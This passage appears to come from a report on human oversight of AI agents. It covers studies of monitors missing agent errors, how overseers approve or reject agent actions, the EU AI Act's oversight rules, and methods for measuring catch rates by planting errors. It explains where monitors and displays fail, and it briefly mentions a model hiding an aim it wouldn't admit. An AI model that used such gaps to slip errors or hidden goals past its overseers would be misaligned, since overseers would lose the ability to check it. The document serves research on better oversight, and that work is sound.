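For example, suppose a monitor misses 10% of an agent's errors when the two models make mistakes for unrelated reasons. Of 100 errors, ten reach the overseer unflagged. If half of the errors instead come from a misunderstanding that both models share, and the monitor misses 60% of those, 35 reach the overseer unflagged. These rates are invented, because none of the studies described here measures how often the models' errors overlap, but they show why a monitor's average performance on artificial errors can be misleading.

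A filter that uses different evidence from the agent should share fewer of its errors. In the system that Hossain and colleagues built, separate software records the agent's actions and tracks which files came from which others, without reading the agent's own account. In a test on 120 violations, the system detected 107, missed seven, and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. File tracking raised the detection rate for violations that depended on earlier steps from 60% to 86%.

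### What experiments with agents have found

Hossain and colleagues also tested what people need to see before they approve an action. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four displays, decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of which would have violated the user's instructions. In the table, a catch is a refused violation and a false alarm is a refused harmless request. The d′ values come from each group's combined decisions.

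| What the display showed | Violations refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 1.26 | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 1.45 | 23 s |
| Exact details, the user's instructions and a full log | 68% | 13% | 1.60 | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 76% | 14% | 1.77 | 33 s |

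People refused more of everything when they had more information, but d′ also rose, which means they got better at telling violations from acceptable actions and weren't just more cautious. The benefit of spelling out the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, the approval rate for violations was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence spelled out than with the full log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 with either display.

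All the consequences in this experiment were correct. The researchers say the next study should include wrong or incomplete ones, to see whether people catch them. Such a study would be much closer to the experiments in which mammography software missed a cancer.

In the last of the three Magentic-UI studies, 12 people checked finished answers, half of which were wrong, using either the ordinary display or a new one. The new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. If the agent's log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the list repeated the error.

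People judged 73% of the answers correctly with the ordinary display and 77% with the new one. The published accuracy and confidence figures imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the whole gain came from no longer rejecting two correct answers. They identified wrong answers faster with the new display (230 seconds compared with 271), but when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher (4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6).

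Some evidence also comes from real work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) followed a person who worked with AI agents on three laboratory experiments, and found that the person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. These figures aren't true catch rates, because the study identified errors from records of corrections, which leave out any error that nobody noticed. Another agent may also have corrected some errors before the person had a chance to.

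None of these studies compared people using a filter that had missed known errors with people checking the same work without it. None tested what people do when an alert fails to appear or a translation of internal activity is wrong, and none tracked people's eyes as they read an agent's log. We therefore can't say how many of the missed errors people saw and dismissed.

### What European law asks

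Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design the high-risk AI systems they supply so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret or disregard its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

The human oversight rules in Article 14 of the EU AI Act don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duty of human oversight is unchanged for the Annex III uses. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mostly gave the EU more time. Many AI agents that write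 software or do research will fall outside both categories, so Article 14 won't cover the people who oversee them.

Knowing about automation bias can help someone who has noticed a problem and is about to defer to the system. It can also lead people to check more, as the warning about the recruitment dashboard did. But it doesn't reveal which fact is missing from a summary, just as the warning about mammogram boxes didn't measurably help people find unmarked cancers.

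A company could therefore teach every overseer about automation bias, and they could still miss most of what the display omits. The duty to enable overseers to detect anomalies is more useful, because a company can test whether they do. The EU has asked for technical standards to support the rules for high-risk systems, but only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

### How an organisation could measure its catch rate

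An organisation can estimate what share of errors its overseers catch by planting known errors in ordinary work and counting how many they find. It can't calculate this from the errors they report, because it doesn't know how many they missed. *DiscoveryAgent* and *ScientistCrew* (2026), which presents AI agents that write scientific papers, both used planted errors this way.

A tester should put errors into a file that the agent is working on, then let the usual monitor and summary run, so that the test measures oversight as it normally operates. Changing a sentence in a finished summary would test the overseer's proofreading instead. The tester also has to block any harmful action that the overseer approves.

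The monitor will flag some of these errors, and the flagged ones show only whether overseers respond to alerts. The organisation should count the unflagged ones separately, because the overseer is the last check on them. If the monitor flags 90% of errors, placing 200 will leave about 20 unflagged. Testers may also overlook whole types of error that real agents make. *ScientistCrew* addressed this by having two people read five finished papers for remaining errors.

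If overseers catch few errors, the display may be misleading them, or the errors may just be hard to find. To tell these apart, a comparison group should check the same work from the raw material, with the same time limit. If this group finds little because it has too much to read, a few people without a time limit can show whether the errors could be found at all. The organisation should also count how often each group rejects sound work, since an overseer who rejects everything would catch every error.

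Records of what people opened help explain why they missed errors. The records show whether someone opened the relevant part of a log and so had a chance to weigh the evidence there. But, as with the students in the spacecraft simulation, they can't show whether someone who opened it overlooked the error or saw it and dismissed it. Asking people, before they decide, what a page contained would help distinguish the two.

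Small tests give very imprecise results. If overseers catch a share p of n placed errors, a common formula for the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 12 catches out of 20 placed errors, this gives an interval from 39% to 78%. The table shows how the interval narrows as more errors are placed, and how many cases overseers would have to review if one case in a hundred contained a placed error.

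| Placed errors | Caught | 95% interval | Cases to review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% | 2,000 |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% | 5,000 |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% | 10,000 |
| 200 | 120 | 53% to 67% | 20,000 |

The real uncertainty is larger if a few people do all the reviewing, because their results depend on their individual habits. Comparing two displays takes even more errors. An organisation would need about 80 errors per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%.

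A software company could get results sooner by planting errors more often, but people search differently when errors are common. It could instead keep planted errors rare, as the American hospital did with its added mammograms, and pool results over several months or share test cases with other companies.

### The case for filters

Nobody could oversee agents at scale without filters, so it is unfair to compare a filtered overseer with one who reads everything. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 tasks a day, 20 of them with a serious error, and its staff can check 200. If the staff choose tasks at random and catch 80% of the errors they could find, they will catch about one error every three days. If a monitor instead selects 200 tasks that include 18 of the 20 with errors, the staff will catch about 11 errors a day, even if they rely on the monitor's highlights and catch only 60%.

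*DiscoveryAgent* provides some evidence for this argument. Eight people had an hour to find planted errors in a research paper written from an AI system's work. Four had the paper and the code. The other four also had records of the research and AI agents that could search them and answer questions. Those with the agents found an average of 3.5 planted errors each, while the first four found one in total. The groups were tiny, and the records alone may have helped, but the difference is very large. One participant also corrected the audit agent, which withdrew its claim of an error after the participant pointed to evidence in a figure.

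Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, wants to train an AI assistant that answers questions about another model, such as whether that model has an aim it wouldn't admit to. Nobody could answer such questions by reading every transcript. But the person who asks would depend on the assistant's answers, and Steinhardt's plan includes making those answers justifiably trustworthy.

Random checks are very easy to beat, however. In the example with 10,000 tasks, the monitor would do better than random selection if the 200 tasks it selected contained just 3% of the errors. The company would learn more by comparing two ways of showing the selected tasks. If one display brought the catch rate from 60% back to 80%, the company would catch between three and four more errors a day without anyone reading more tasks.

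A large number of requests is therefore a better reason to review only some of them than to show reviewers less about each one. In the approval experiment, people who saw the full log took a median of 39 seconds per request and refused many more violations than people who saw a short description. An organisation that receives thousands of requests might not have 39 seconds for each, but it could use a monitor to choose which ones people review.

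Random checks of the remaining tasks are still worthwhile, but they can't show how much a good monitor misses. If staff checked 20 of the 9,800 unselected tasks each day, they would come across one of the two missed errors about once in eight months. They could estimate the miss rate much sooner by deliberately placing errors in the tasks.

Software can also handle some cases without a person. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block actions automatically, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 test runs instead of 52, but completed 100 harmless tasks instead of 104. They suggest passing the cases that the monitor can't judge to a person, with a clear statement of the missing evidence. Violations that the monitor wrongly judges safe would still go through unless someone checked those too.
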